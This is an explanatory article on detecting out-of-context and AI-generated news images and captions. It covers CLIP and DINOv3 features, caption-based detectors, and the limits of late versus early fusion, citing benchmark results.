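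In *MIC*, Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) took 4,406 New York Times photos and had an image generator change one small detail in each so that the photo no longer matched its caption. For example, a parking sign in Brooklyn became a Mexico City bus-lane sign, and a Chinese flag outside China's liaison office in Hong Kong became a South African one. They used CLIP ViT-L/14 to separate the original pairs from the edited ones, with a threshold tuned on separate data.

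CLIP's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two classes, was about 40 out of 100 on both test sets. Half of the pairs were edited, so random guessing would score about 50 and giving every pair the same label would score 33. The result suggests that the threshold put most pairs in the same class. A multimodal language model that the team trained for the task scored 94.9 and 90.3, so the images contain enough information to separate the pairs. Some of that information may be traces of the editing, since every inconsistent image came from a generator.

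CLIP compresses the whole image into one embedding and the whole caption into another. One changed sign therefore has little effect on the score, because the street, truck and snow still match the caption.

"The mayor rescues a resident" and "A resident rescues the mayor" contain the same words, but CLIP seldom needs to tell such captions apart in training, because the other texts in a batch are usually about something else. In an early experiment, Radford and colleagues used a "bag of words", a text encoding that records which words occur but not their order. Even without word order, the contrastive task of matching images with captions taught the model to recognize objects four times as efficiently as predicting the captions' words did. The finished CLIP's text encoder does receive the words in order, but training gives it little reason to use that information.

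*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) makes this argument mathematically. It argues that a text encoder can align texts with images as its training requires and still fail to distinguish a caption from a version with words swapped or replaced. Researchers test CLIP for this failure by checking whether the original caption scores higher than the altered one.

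Negation causes a similar problem. "Rescuers found no survivors" shares most of its words with "Rescuers found survivors", and people seldom caption a picture with what is missing from it. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) cites another 2025 paper, *Vision-language models do not understand negation*, whose title states its finding. A forger who reverses a caption by adding "not" may therefore hardly change the similarity score.

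CLIP reads only the beginning of a long text. Radford and colleagues give the limit as 76 tokens (words or parts of words), though people usually quote 77 for the released model. Both are roughly 50 to 60 English words. The limit rarely matters for a news caption, but it does for the articles in VLDBench, where a false claim in the third paragraph would not affect the score. SigLIP does not solve this, because Zhai and colleagues kept at most 16 tokens per text when they trained their English models.

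A low score can also be a false alarm, because honest news photos often show only part of what the text describes. Luo and colleagues mention a caption about Mitt Romney and Rand Paul at a rally, paired with a photo of Romney alone. The pair was out of context, but Paul's absence did not prove it, since genuine captions often name people who are not pictured.

The opposite error occurs when a picture fits the text but the text misleads by omission. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews, which show a headline and an image without the article. In some misleading previews, the image only sets the scene and the headline omits an outcome or a controversy, so a better headline would fix the problem. A similarity score cannot detect this omission because the missing fact is in neither the headline nor the image.

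### Do newer encoders help?

Replacing CLIP with SigLIP does not seem to make much difference. *COVE* (2025) tests three encoders in a system that reconstructs the original context of a photo. On the NewsCLIPpings validation set, accuracy was the same with SigLIP as with CLIP ViT-L/14, and one percentage point lower with the smaller ViT-B/32. The system also uses evidence from the web, which may hide differences between the encoders. Still, the result gives no sign that SigLIP's yes-or-no training makes it better at detecting mismatched pairs.

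Another approach keeps the encoder and compares smaller pieces. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *UNMATCH*, start from the problem that a misleading pair can share its topic, objects and scene with a true one and differ in a single person, place, action or time. Their system uses a frozen SigLIP, which produces an embedding for each token of the text and for each of 196 patches of the image. It then works in both directions:

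- For each token, it finds the most similar patch. A token with no good match may be a part of the claim that the image does not support.
- For each patch, it finds the most similar token. A patch with no good match shows something that the claim does not mention.

The system summarizes these best matches in nine numbers, including the lower quartile as well as the average, because a good average can hide a few badly supported words. It repeats this with larger patches, for 27 numbers in all, and gives them to a classifier along with the usual embeddings of the whole image and text.

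Li and colleagues tested this on 838 image-claim pairs from the fact-checking site Snopes, 641 of them false. The full system had a macro-F1 of 69.8, compared with 67.9 for a classifier that used only the whole-image and whole-text embeddings. This 1.9-point gain is small, given that scores varied by about 1.4 points across only three runs. A classifier that saw only the text scored 57.9, so the images contributed.

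In a second experiment, the team tested whether the system responds to the pairing. They shuffled the images among the true pairs and did not retrain the classifier. The average probability of "false" rose from 39% to 61%, and the AUROC for separating shuffled pairs from intact ones was 81%. That result is respectable, but arbitrary mismatches like these are the easiest kind to detect.

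## Why do CLIP's image features help to spot synthetic pictures, and do captions add anything?

If a forger generates a picture of the mayor leaving in the boat and writes a matching caption, a detector has to find signs of generation in the picture itself. CLIP can help with that too. The detector ignores the caption and passes CLIP's embedding of the image to a small classifier trained on photos and generated pictures. The classifier is usually linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding *v* by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability, σ(*w* · *v* + *b*), where *w* is the list of weights and σ is the sigmoid function. CLIP itself stays frozen. OpenAI trained it only to match images with texts, so it is not obvious why this should work.

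### Training on one generator, testing on others

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) reports the experiment that made the method popular. Detectors at the time were usually whole networks trained on real and fake images. The team first tested one trained on 360,000 photos and 360,000 fakes from ProGAN, an early image generator. It did fairly well on generators of the same type. On a latent diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion, it recognized 99.6% of the photos but only 3% of the fakes. The network had learned to detect traces typical of ProGAN and similar generators, and it classified everything else as real.

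Ojha and colleagues then froze CLIP ViT-L/14 and trained only a linear classifier on the same ProGAN data. It was about 82% accurate on images from generators of other designs, compared with 53% to 58% for the trained networks. It averaged 81.4% across all 19 test sets, but the average fell to 60.6% when they trained CLIP's own weights for the task instead. A version without any further training did slightly better, averaging 84.3%. It stored the embeddings of the training images and gave each new image the most common label among its nine nearest neighbors.

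### Where such detectors stand now

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained the 2023 detector on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on four collections of pictures from social media and AI-art sites, where it averaged only 61.7%. The same kind of classifier did far better with newer encoders. With the best of them, DINOv3, which learned from images without captions, it reached 94.0%, compared with 85.0% for the best specialized detector.

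An earlier paper by the same team, *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025), has a stricter test. The fakes were Midjourney pictures posted after the encoders' training ended, and the real images were private photos of a campus, so no encoder could have seen any of them. The table gives the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on fakes, so guessing scores 50%.

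| Encoder | Trained with text? | Four web collections | Images new to every encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | Yes | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| MetaCLIP 2 (2025) | Yes | 84.2% | 51.4% |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | Yes | 89.9% | 68.1% |
| DINOv2 (2023) | No | 63.6% | 47.6% |
| DINOv3 (2025) | No | 94.0% | 94.5% |

Perception Encoder scored low in the last column because its classifier labeled 56% of the private photos as fake, even though it detected 92% of the new fakes.

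Generated pictures are harder to detect after they have been shared or recaptured. The DINOv3 classifier caught 93% of them in their original form, 71% after they had passed through a social media app, and 65% after someone had recaptured them from a screen or a print. It also did poorly on partial edits, scoring between 45% and 61% on three sets of pictures in which AI had repainted one region. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the embedding summarizes the whole picture, most of which is still real. A face swap like those in DGM4 could escape such a classifier for the same reason.

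### Why does it work?

Ojha and colleagues think CLIP's features work because nobody tuned them to one generator. A network trained on ProGAN's fakes keeps only the features that separate those fakes from photos, while CLIP keeps many others that may help with the next generator. The drop from 81.4% to 60.6% when they trained CLIP supports this. So does a similar result in *Simplicity Prevails*, where light training of Perception Encoder's weights cut its accuracy on one web collection from 95.9% to 63.5%. But breadth does not explain why newer encoders do so much better than CLIP on pictures from the web, since CLIP's features are broad too.

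Zhou and colleagues argue that the newer encoders' training data included many generated pictures, because the web is full of them. To test this, they compared two versions of DINOv3 with the same architecture, one pretrained on web images and the other on satellite images. On one collection, both correctly identified more than 93% of the real images, but the web version detected 90% of the fakes and the satellite version only 12%. This is suggestive, but the satellite data also lacked faces, rooms and paintings, which could also explain the gap.

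The team also checked which phrases each encoder placed closest to generated pictures. CLIP's were mostly content words such as "portrait" and "urban". Perception Encoder's were "AI generated" and, for Midjourney's pictures, "midjourney_images", which suggests that it had learned from captions that named the source. However, the team ran this check only on fakes. MetaCLIP, a 2023 encoder, also matched most of the fakes with "AI generated", yet a classifier using its features called more than half of the real images fake.

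Another possible explanation is that the features retain low-level detail, such as fine texture, that helps to identify generated images. CLIP processes an image in layers, and the early ones mostly capture edges and textures, while the late ones mostly capture meaning. Or and Azencot (2025), in *Unraveling Hidden Representations*, found that the middle layers separated real from fake images better than the first or last. With the best of these layers, 15 training images were enough for an average accuracy above 90%. But they trained a separate classifier for each generator, so this result does not show that the classifiers would work on images from a new one. *Reading, Not Adapting* (2026) also argues that using only the final layer misses useful evidence, and proposes a detector that uses several layers of a frozen DINOv3.

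In *Multi-Feature Fusion Approach for Generative AI Images Detection*, Sendjasni and Larabi (2026) combined CLIP's final embedding with 108 measurements of contrast and texture. They report that the combination beat each part alone, which suggests that the embedding loses some useful detail. The CLIP model they used, ViT-B/32, may lose more than ViT-L/14 because it divides the image into coarser patches.

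Low-level detail cannot be the whole explanation, at least for the newer encoders. One benchmark in *Simplicity Prevails* has a part designed to isolate low-level traces and another with images degraded heavily enough to destroy them. DINOv3 averaged 84% on the first part and 89% on the second, while CNNSpot, a detector from 2020, fell from 77% to 50%.

Mostly content and style survive the degradation, and the classifiers may only be detecting differences in these between the real and fake sets. Some of the web collections took real pictures from hashtags such as #photography and fakes from hashtags such as #AIart, so a classifier could score well on them by telling snapshots from fantasy art. None of these results rules that out, so the 94% may overstate how well DINOv3 would do on a fake news photo.

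*Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that CLIP and DINOv2 capture different information. Its face-forgery detector, which uses every layer of both encoders, had a mean AUROC of 92.2% on unfamiliar datasets, three points above the next best detector, which used DINOv2 alone. The two detectors differ in other ways too, so adding CLIP may not explain the whole gain.

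Without further training, every detector they tested scored between 33% and 60% on faces from eight recent generators, including GPT-image2 and FLUX.2-max. After training on five fakes from each generator and an equal number of real faces, their own detector reached 91.4%. That is encouraging for anyone who can get a few examples of a new generator's output. But the fakes and the real faces came from different collections, so the detector may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

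### Captions written from the image

Some detectors use text as well when they judge whether an image is synthetic, and it matters where the text comes from. A caption that a model writes from the image is a function of the image. If *x* is the image, *g* the captioning model and *y* the label, then

P(*y* | *x*, *g*(*x*)) = P(*y* | *x*).

A caption generated from the image adds no independent evidence, because anyone who has the image could produce it. It may still help a detector, because the detector works from an embedding that has lost part of the picture. The caption may present some of that content in a more usable form. A caption published with the image can also add facts or lies from outside the picture. For example, "The mayor visits Mill Street on Tuesday" gives a checker a person, a place and a day, while "A man standing in a flooded street" only describes what the photo already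 shows.

*CAMME* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses captions written by the BLIP captioning model when a picture's original prompt is missing. The detector computes three embeddings for each picture: one of the image, from a frozen CLIP-type encoder, one of the text, and one of the image's frequency pattern, which records how much fine and coarse detail it contains. A cross-attention layer mixes the three embeddings, and a classifier uses their average to decide whether the picture is synthetic. The team trained the detector on pictures from one generator at a time and tested it on pictures from the others.

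CAMME's main result is misleading. Its average F1 on natural scenes was 77.7%, 12.6 points above the next best method, but half of the test images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would get an F1 of 66.7%. CAMME often came close to doing that. When it was trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested on a generator called ADM, it caught 98.9% of the fakes, but its accuracy was 50.1%.

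| | Scenes, F1 | Scenes, accuracy | Faces, F1 | Faces, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMME | 77.7% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 56.0% |
| CLIP image features alone | 41.5% | 64.3% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| DE-FAKE, an older detector with captions | 33.3% | 61.3% | 16.0% | 52.2% |
| Calling everything fake | 66.7% | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |

(CAMME's 68.9% is the average of the paper's detailed results, which do not add up to the 70.7% in its summary column.)

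On faces, CAMME scored 13 points higher in F1 than the image-only CLIP classifier but 14 points lower in accuracy. On scenes, CAMME had the highest accuracy, but UnivConv2B, another image-only detector, reached 67.0%. UnivConv2B tends to label unfamiliar fakes as real, so its F1 was only 39.7%. Most of CAMME's apparent F1 lead over UnivConv2B therefore reflects how each detector labels unfamiliar pictures by default.

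The team also removed one embedding at a time, using two of the five training generators. F1 was 79.7% with image and text, 79.4% with image and frequency, 68.8% with text and frequency, and 81.4% with all three. Adding text to image and frequency therefore raised F1 by 2 points. The team did not test the image embedding alone, so we can't tell from this experiment what text adds to it. In a separate comparison, combining the embeddings with cross-attention scored 81.6%, while simply joining them scored 71.6%. These are also F1 scores and have the same problem.

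Generated captions can also be wrong. BLIP described one video frame as "a woman with a necklace on a table", although the frame showed neither a necklace nor a table. Khan and colleagues blame such captions for poor results after training on faces from YouTube.

### Captions published with the image

Photos have no prompts, which makes prompts a problem as training text, even though they seem the most useful text for spotting generated pictures. If the fakes in a dataset come with prompts and the photos with ordinary captions, a detector can learn to tell them apart by the wording.

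The dataset for the Defactify shared task, a competition in which every team works with the same data, avoids this shortcut. Roy, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection*, took 16,000 captioned photos from COCO and gave each caption to five generators. This produced 96,000 pairs, with each caption attached to one photo and five generated pictures, so a detector cannot tell from the caption alone which picture is the photo. The real and fake pictures also have the same subjects, unlike those in the web collections. A caption could still help in combination with the image, for example if generated pictures follow it more literally than photos do.

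*NAU-QMUL* (Guo and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a competition system that combined a caption embedding from BERT, a widely used text encoder, with an image embedding from CLIP ViT-B/32. One classifier predicted whether the picture was generated, and another predicted which generator made it. The system came fifth in both tasks, with F1 scores of 83.2% and 48.9%. The organizers' baseline, which used only the image's frequency pattern, scored 80.1% and 44.9%. Guo and Zubiaga did not test a version without text, so the small gain may come from CLIP rather than the captions.

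Even the 83.2% is hard to interpret. If the test set has the same five-to-one ratio of generated to real pictures as the full dataset, calling every picture generated would give an F1 of 91% for the generated class. The entry looks better if the organizers averaged F1 over both classes, but the paper does not say whether they did.

On the validation data, the F1 for the first task was 99.6%, more than 16 points higher. One reason may be that the team used their trained model to label the test pairs, then added its most confident labels to both the training and validation data. Part of the validation score could then measure agreement with the model's own labels. Guo and Zubiaga acknowledge that this may have inflated their results.

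Huang and colleagues tested their MiRAGeNews detector with and without captions, but the image-only version was already so accurate that captions could add little.

### Fixed phrases

A phrase such as "a real photo" is the same for every image, so it adds no evidence about any one image, but it can help a classifier use what the encoder has already learned. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of "AI generated" and "a real photo" and labeled the image with the closer phrase. Using Perception Encoder and no detector training, this method averaged 86.5% accuracy over nine sets of web pictures. An ordinary linear classifier, which starts from random weights, reached 84.8% after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

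They then used the two phrase embeddings as the classifier's starting weights and trained it on the same images. Accuracy rose to 92.9%. With MoEViE, another encoder trained on images and text, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 98.5%, above the 94.3% of an ordinary classifier on DINOv3. The team also trained the new version at a learning rate 50 times lower, so the starting weights were not the only change. The method needs an encoder that connects the phrase with generated pictures, and the original CLIP apparently does not make that connection.

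Phrases may not be the only way to improve detection with Perception Encoder. *SSAFE* (2026) uses only a linear classifier and carefully selected training images, with no text, and reports better results than specialized detectors. Cai and colleagues also found that, along the direction that best separated real from generated web pictures, the two overlapped by 1.1% in Perception Encoder's features and 9.0% in DINOv3's. The ordinary classifier therefore probably scored lower on Perception Encoder because it failed to use information that the features already contained.

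## What can late fusion detect, and what can it never see?

A late-fusion detector scores the photo and the caption separately, then combines the scores. This works when the photo or the caption on its own contains signs of forgery. It fails on out-of-context pairs, because the photo and caption are both genuine and neither score measures how well they fit together.

### From two scores to one verdict

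An image model uses only the photo to estimate the probability *p* that the pair is forged. A text model uses only the caption to make its own estimate, *q*. A combiner turns *p* and *q* into one score for the pair.

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to average them. In the earlier example, the flood photo scored 0.9 and its caption 0.3, so the average was 0.6. A weighted sum gives the more reliable model more influence. If the image model has a weight of 0.7 and the text model 0.3, the same pair scores 0.72.

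Huang and colleagues' MiRAGeNews detector averages logits instead of probabilities. The logit of *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. An image score of 0.9 and a text score of 0.3 have logits of 2.20 and −0.85. These average 0.67, which the sigmoid function converts back to a probability of 0.66. If the image score rose to 0.99, averaging logits would give the pair 0.87, while averaging probabilities would give only about 0.65. An extreme score therefore counts for more when the detector averages logits.

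The third option is to train a small classifier on the two scores, so that it learns the weights from examples. Sharma and Patil did this with logistic regression and two classifiers built from decision trees.

### Training the combiner on unseen examples

A trained combiner needs scores from the text and image models on correctly labeled examples. Those examples should not come from the data the two models were trained on, because their scores on that data are misleadingly good. Suppose the text model has memorized its training captions and gets 99% of them right, but only 65% of new ones. The image model gets 85% of its training photos right and 80% of new ones. A combiner that learns from the training scores will rely almost entirely on the text model, which is the worse of the two on new posts. *Max-Margin Stacking and Sparse Regularization for Linear Classifier Combination and Selection*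 (2011) gives this overfitting as the reason for training the combiner on separate examples.

The usual remedy is stacked generalization, or stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992. Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, describe the procedure. For a text-image detector it goes as follows:

1. Split the training pairs into equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside, train the text and image models on the others, and use them to score the fold that they have not seen.
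3. Repeat this until every pair has an "out-of-fold" score from each modality.
4. Train the combiner on these scores.
5. Retrain the text and image models on all the training pairs, and use them with the combiner on new posts.

Sharma and Patil used five folds. Ting and Witten used ten.

Repeated items, such as the captions in NewsCLIPpings, cause a problem when their genuine and fake copies land in different folds. A text model that memorizes captions and was trained on the genuine copy will label the fake copy genuine. The combiner could then learn to reverse the text score, which would be useless on new captions. Keeping both copies in the same fold avoids this.

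Ting and Witten also tested whether a combiner should receive each model's probabilities or only its chosen class. They combined three learning algorithms on ten classification datasets, none of which paired text with images. A linear combiner beat the best single model on nine datasets and tied on the tenth when it received probabilities, but it won on five and lost on two when it received only the chosen classes. A decision tree is a more flexible combiner, but when it received the probabilities, it lost to the best single model on seven datasets.

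### The practical advantages

The text and image models do not need to train on pairs. One can train on a collection of machine-written articles and the other on a collection of generated pictures, and both are much easier to find than a collection of forged pairs. Combining the models' outputs with a fixed average requires no labeled pairs either, while a trained combiner needs some but has few weights to learn.

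Late fusion also lets a developer retrain the image model when a new image generator appears, without changing the text model. The combiner may need retraining too, because a score of 0.8 from the retrained image model may not mean the same as 0.8 from the old one. Separate scores also help a moderator decide what to check. If the photo scores 0.9 and the caption 0.3, the photo needs a closer look.

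If a post has no picture, a late-fusion detector can fall back on the text score, but it will usually be less accurate. Sharma and Patil removed one modality at a time across all their fusion methods and three datasets. Average macro-precision was 4.8 points lower without the text and 13.4 points lower without the image. On MiRAGeNews, the drop without the image was 21.7 points, so the text score is a poor substitute there.

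### Two photos, two captions

A is the flood photo, B is the library photo, and *a* and *b* are their captions. The forger swaps the captions, which produces two fake pairs from the same four items.

| | Flood caption (*a*) | Library caption (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Flood photo (A) | Genuine | Fake |
| Library photo (B) | Fake | Genuine |

Photo A, photo B and both captions each appear in one genuine pair and one fake pair. An image model given only photo A therefore has no better estimate than a 50% chance that the pair is fake, and the same goes for the other three items. All four pairs reach the combiner as the same two numbers, 0.5 and 0.5. A combiner must give identical inputs the same answer, so it gets two of the four pairs right, however complicated it is.

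Real models rarely output exactly 50%. Suppose the scores vary by chance and the combiner adds them up, with or without weights. Let *f* be the photo's contribution and *g* the caption's. The scores of the two genuine pairs add up to

[*f*(A) + *g*(*a*)] + [*f*(B) + *g*(*b*)]

and the scores of the two fakes add up to

[*f*(A) + *g*(*b*)] + [*f*(B) + *g*(*a*)].

These totals contain the same four terms, so they are equal. If both fakes scored above the threshold and both genuine pairs scored below it, the fakes would have the higher total, so at least one verdict must be wrong. The AUROC is also exactly 50%, whatever the scores are. Unless there are ties, equal totals mean that one class has both the highest and the lowest score, so the fake scores higher in two of the four possible comparisons with a genuine pair and lower in the other two.

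A nonlinear combiner has one way around this. If A and *a* both happened to score 0.6 while B and *b* both scored 0.4, it could learn that equal scores mean a genuine pair. It would then be using the scores only to identify four items it had already seen. With thousands of photos and captions, many unrelated items have similar scores, and there is no reason to expect a new photo to score the same as its own caption.

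*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) used about a million genuine news pairs and an equal number of fakes, made by randomly mismatching photos and captions on the same topic. Classifiers given only the captions or only the photos were 50.0% accurate, while a nonlinear classifier given both embeddings reached 96.5%. On a part of NewsCLIPpings with more convincing mismatches, the figures were 50.0% for captions, 53.7% for photos and 84.0% for both. The photo-only classifier probably did slightly better than chance because NewsCLIPpings balances only its captions, and the program that built it could choose some photos as replacements more often than others.

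The VERITE benchmark uses a partial version of this balance. Each original photo appears once with its true caption and once with a false one, and each true caption appears once with its own photo and once with a wrong one. But the false captions and wrong photos occur only in fake pairs, so a model could still identify a fake from the caption or photo alone. Text-only models scored between 33% and 44% on the benchmark's three classes, where guessing would give about 33%, so the wording apparently still contained a few clues.

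### Joining the embeddings is not enough

Early fusion in its simplest form passes the joined embeddings to one classifier, which seems to give it access to the whole pair. If the classifier is linear, the same proof applies. With *v* for the image embedding, *t* for the text embedding and *w* for the weights, its score is

*w* · [*v*; *t*] + *b* = *w*ᵥ · *v* + *w*ₜ · *t* + *b*.

Here *b* is a constant, and *w*ᵥ and *w*ₜ are the parts of *w* that apply to the photo and the caption. The first term depends only on the photo and the second only on the caption, so the score is again a sum of two separate parts. Logistic regression, one of three classifiers Sharma and Patil used on joined embeddings, is a linear classifier of this kind, so that version of their early fusion could not check whether the photo and caption matched.

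Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such models "additive". They made an artificial dataset in which each item was two lists of numbers, standing in for an image and a text. The label depended on the sign of the dot product of two underlying vectors. A linear classifier reached 52.8% accuracy, close to guessing, while a small neural network reached 99.0%.

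Multiplying the photo and caption embeddings can separate genuine pairs from mismatched ones. If each embedding is a single number, 1 for the flood photo and caption and −1 for the library photo and caption, the product is 1 for both genuine pairs and −1 for both fakes. The dot product adds up many such products, one for each position in the embeddings, and cosine similarity is a scaled dot product. In the invented CLIP example, a similarity threshold of 0.25 would separate the matching pairs from the mismatches. A developer can therefore add the similarity to a late-fusion system as a third score. This makes the system a hybrid, because computing that score requires both embeddings at once.

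Supplying the product of the text and image embeddings also seems to help classifiers that could learn it themselves. *Twitter-COMMs* (Biamby, Luo and colleagues, 2021) trained detectors on tweets about climate change, COVID-19 and military vehicles, some of which had their images replaced. On random mismatches about climate change, joined CLIP embeddings gave 87.1% accuracy. Adding the dot product raised this to 93.1%, and multiplying the two embeddings position by position gave 93.4%. On harder mismatches about COVID-19, the figures were 68.8%, 78.5% and 78.1%. The classifier was probably nonlinear, and so able to learn the product itself, because it did far better than chance with joined embeddings alone and had about 600,000 weights, far more than a linear classifier would need.

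A nonlinear classifier can compare the photo with the caption, but it may not do so. Hessel and Lee devised a check that removes any such comparison from a trained model's scores:

1. Run the model on every combination of text and image in the test set, including the mismatched ones.
2. For each text, average the scores over all images. For each image, average the scores over all texts.
3. Replace each pair's score with its text average plus its image average, minus the overall average.

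If accuracy barely falls, the comparison contributed little. In the two-photo example, a perfect detector gives the fakes 1 and the genuine pairs 0. All the averages are 0.5, so every pair scores 0.5 and the detector can no longer tell fakes from genuine pairs. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures that its makers balanced to require both text and image, the check cut a model's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. On seven tasks with social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet, it often made little or no difference. Those models could have used interactions between text and image, but mostly had not.

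### When separate scores are enough

Late fusion does much better if a pair counts as fake whenever either half is synthetic, because the label then doesn't depend on whether the caption suits the photo. If each half scores 1 when a machine made it and 0 otherwise, the sum is 0 for a fully authentic pair and at least 1 for every fake, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates them.

If one model gives a probability *p* that the text is synthetic and another gives a probability *q* that the image is, the probability that at least one is synthetic is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), assuming the two are independent. For scores of 0.9 and 0.3, this is 0.93, while the average is 0.6. A false alarm from either model also raises the combined score.

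The MiRAGeNews detector gives an idea of what two scores can add, although both halves of every fake in that dataset are synthetic, so it does not test pairs with only one synthetic half. Averaging the logits helped on four test sets with news outlets and image generators that were absent from training:

| | Fakes caught | Real pairs wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 71.3% | 17.2% | 75.6% |
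| Text model | 91.6% | 40.6% | 79.0% |
| Average of their logits | 91.0% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

The text model caught most fakes but also flagged many genuine captions from the BBC and CNN. The image model raised fewer false alarms, and averaging the two models' outputs corrected many of the text model's false alarms while missing almost no additional fakes. This worked without training the combiner because the two models made different mistakes.

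In some human-made misinformation, the falsehood is also in only one half of the pair. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 200 random pairs from COSMOS, a benchmark that uses false claims from Snopes. In 41% of them, the picture only illustrated a false claim, as when a claim about dead people voting came with a loosely related image. In another 7%, the caption only reinforced the message of a manipulated image. The other 52% were miscaptioned photos, where the relationship between text and image matters.

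Adding a second modality can lower accuracy when one half of the pair carries most of the information. In a Twitter dataset with many edited images, an image-only classifier was 83.7% accurate, and adding the text lowered this to 80.5%. The dataset had only 410 training images for over 16,000 tweets, so the same images appeared with many different texts. A version of the classifier that used both modalities classified one image the same way with each of three different captions.

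### Image verdicts in a fact-checking system

An image detector can also serve as one source of evidence in a larger system. In February 2026, Sagar and colleagues tested this with a fact-checker built on a multimodal language model. The model first investigates the text and the image separately. It chooses tools such as web search and image analysis, tries several lines of investigation and pursues those that score best for useful evidence. Then one language-model agent argues against the claim and another defends it, both citing the collected evidence. A third judges the debate and labels the pair real, false in the text, false in the image, or false in both.

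A second version of the system also received an image detector's verdict, "real" or "fake", with its confidence. This verdict entered the evidence at the start of the investigation, and the debating agents and the judge could use it too. The table compares both versions with five image detectors working alone.

| | MMFakeBench, accuracy | MMFakeBench, F1 | DGM4, accuracy | DGM4, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
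| Image detectors alone | 0.26–0.79 | 0.26–0.53 | 0.45–0.51 | 0.33–0.49 |
| Fact-checker | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Fact-checker with image verdicts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Adding the verdicts increased both false alarms and missed fakes. On DGM4, even the original fact-checker was less accurate than a program that labels every pair fake, which would score about 66%. One reason may be that most DGM4 fakes combine an edited face with an unedited caption. A web search will tend to confirm such a caption, so a good image detector matters most on this dataset.

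The detectors apparently were not good enough. Sagar and colleagues present the detectors' scores as results for judging whole claims, but the team seems to have scored them on whether the photo was edited. On DGM4, four of the five detectors had an accuracy of 45% or 46% and an average recall (the share of each class labeled correctly, averaged across classes) of about 50%. A detector that calls almost everything real would get these results if about 46% of the items were real. Only 34% of DGM4's pairs are genuine, but 46% of its photos are unedited. These four detectors therefore seem to have missed nearly all the edits.

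The MMFakeBench results do not fit the pair labels either. One detector, FatFormer, had an accuracy of 79% and an average recall of 53%. If 70% of the items were fake, as in the full dataset, a detector with that recall could not have exceeded about 72% accuracy. The low F1 scores are therefore weak evidence about how well image authenticity predicts the truth of a claim.

In one of the paper's examples, the InfoSwap program had replaced a face in a news photo, and the detector confidently classified the photo as real. Because of this error, the fact-checker stopped examining the image early. It then found sources that supported the caption and accepted the pair. In another, the detector correctly identified an obviously synthetic picture, and the system reached the right answer.

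In a trained late-fusion system, a combiner trained on out-of-fold scores would have given the detector little weight because of its poor record. Here, the language model received a confident verdict without that record. The experiment is good evidence against passing unreliable verdicts to a fact-checker, but it does not rule out a benefit from a more accurate detector or from a combiner that learns how much weight to give the detector.

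### Why a synthetic image does not make a claim false

Even a perfect image detector would only determine whether a picture is synthetic, while a fact-checker must determine whether the claim is true. If the mayor visited Mill Street on Tuesday, a report of the visit is true even if someone illustrates it with a generated picture. Sagar and colleagues partly overlook this in their fact-checker's design, because they assume that a claim cannot be real if either the text or the image is confidently fake. Under that rule, correctly labeling the image "synthetic" could lead the system to reject a true report.

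In a collection where generated pictures mostly accompany made-up stories, a synthetic image is good evidence that the claim is false. It is much weaker evidence where newsrooms and ordinary users also illustrate true stories with generated pictures. A combiner trained on one kind of collection may therefore give the image score the wrong weight on the other kind.

The caption's wording also matters. Papadopoulos and colleagues rewrote VERITE's captions to begin with phrases like "Photograph showing", so that each caption makes a claim about the picture itself. "Photograph showing the mayor on Mill Street" is false if the picture came from an image generator, even if the mayor was there.

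## How does early fusion let text and image inform each other?

The simplest early-fusion designs combine one embedding of the whole photo with one of the whole caption. Richer designs let individual words interact with individual parts of the photo, which helps a detector locate an edited face or an altered word.

### Joining, subtracting and multiplying embeddings

A nonlinear classifier can solve the swapped-caption case from joined text and image embeddings, but a linear one cannot. The nonlinear classifier has to learn from examples how to compare the text with the image, so developers often supply a comparison themselves.

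Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, supply several at once. They freeze CLIP, scale the image embedding *v* and the text embedding *t* to length 1 and build the vector

*z* = [*v*; *t*; *v* − *t*; *v* ⊙ *t*; *s*]

where ⊙ multiplies the embeddings position by position and *s* is their cosine similarity. If each embedding has *d* numbers, *z* has 4*d* + 1. With CLIP ViT-L/14, *d* is 768 and *z* has 3,073 numbers. The embeddings themselves preserve what the photo and caption each contain. The difference is meant to show where they disagree, the product where both are strong, and the similarity how well they match overall.

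These parts overlap a good deal. A weighted sum of *v* − *t* is a weighted sum of *v* minus a weighted sum of *t*, so a linear classifier that has *v* and *t* gains nothing from the difference. The similarity is the sum of the numbers in *v* ⊙ *t*, so a linear classifier can calculate it from the product.

| Pair | *v* | *t* | *v* − *t* | *v* ⊙ *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood photo, flood caption | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
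| Library photo, library caption | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flood photo, library caption | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Library photo, flood caption | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Genuine pairs have a difference of 0 and fakes have differences of 2 or −2, so no single threshold on the difference separates them. A nonlinear classifier can separate them by the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. A single threshold of 0 on the product also separates them.

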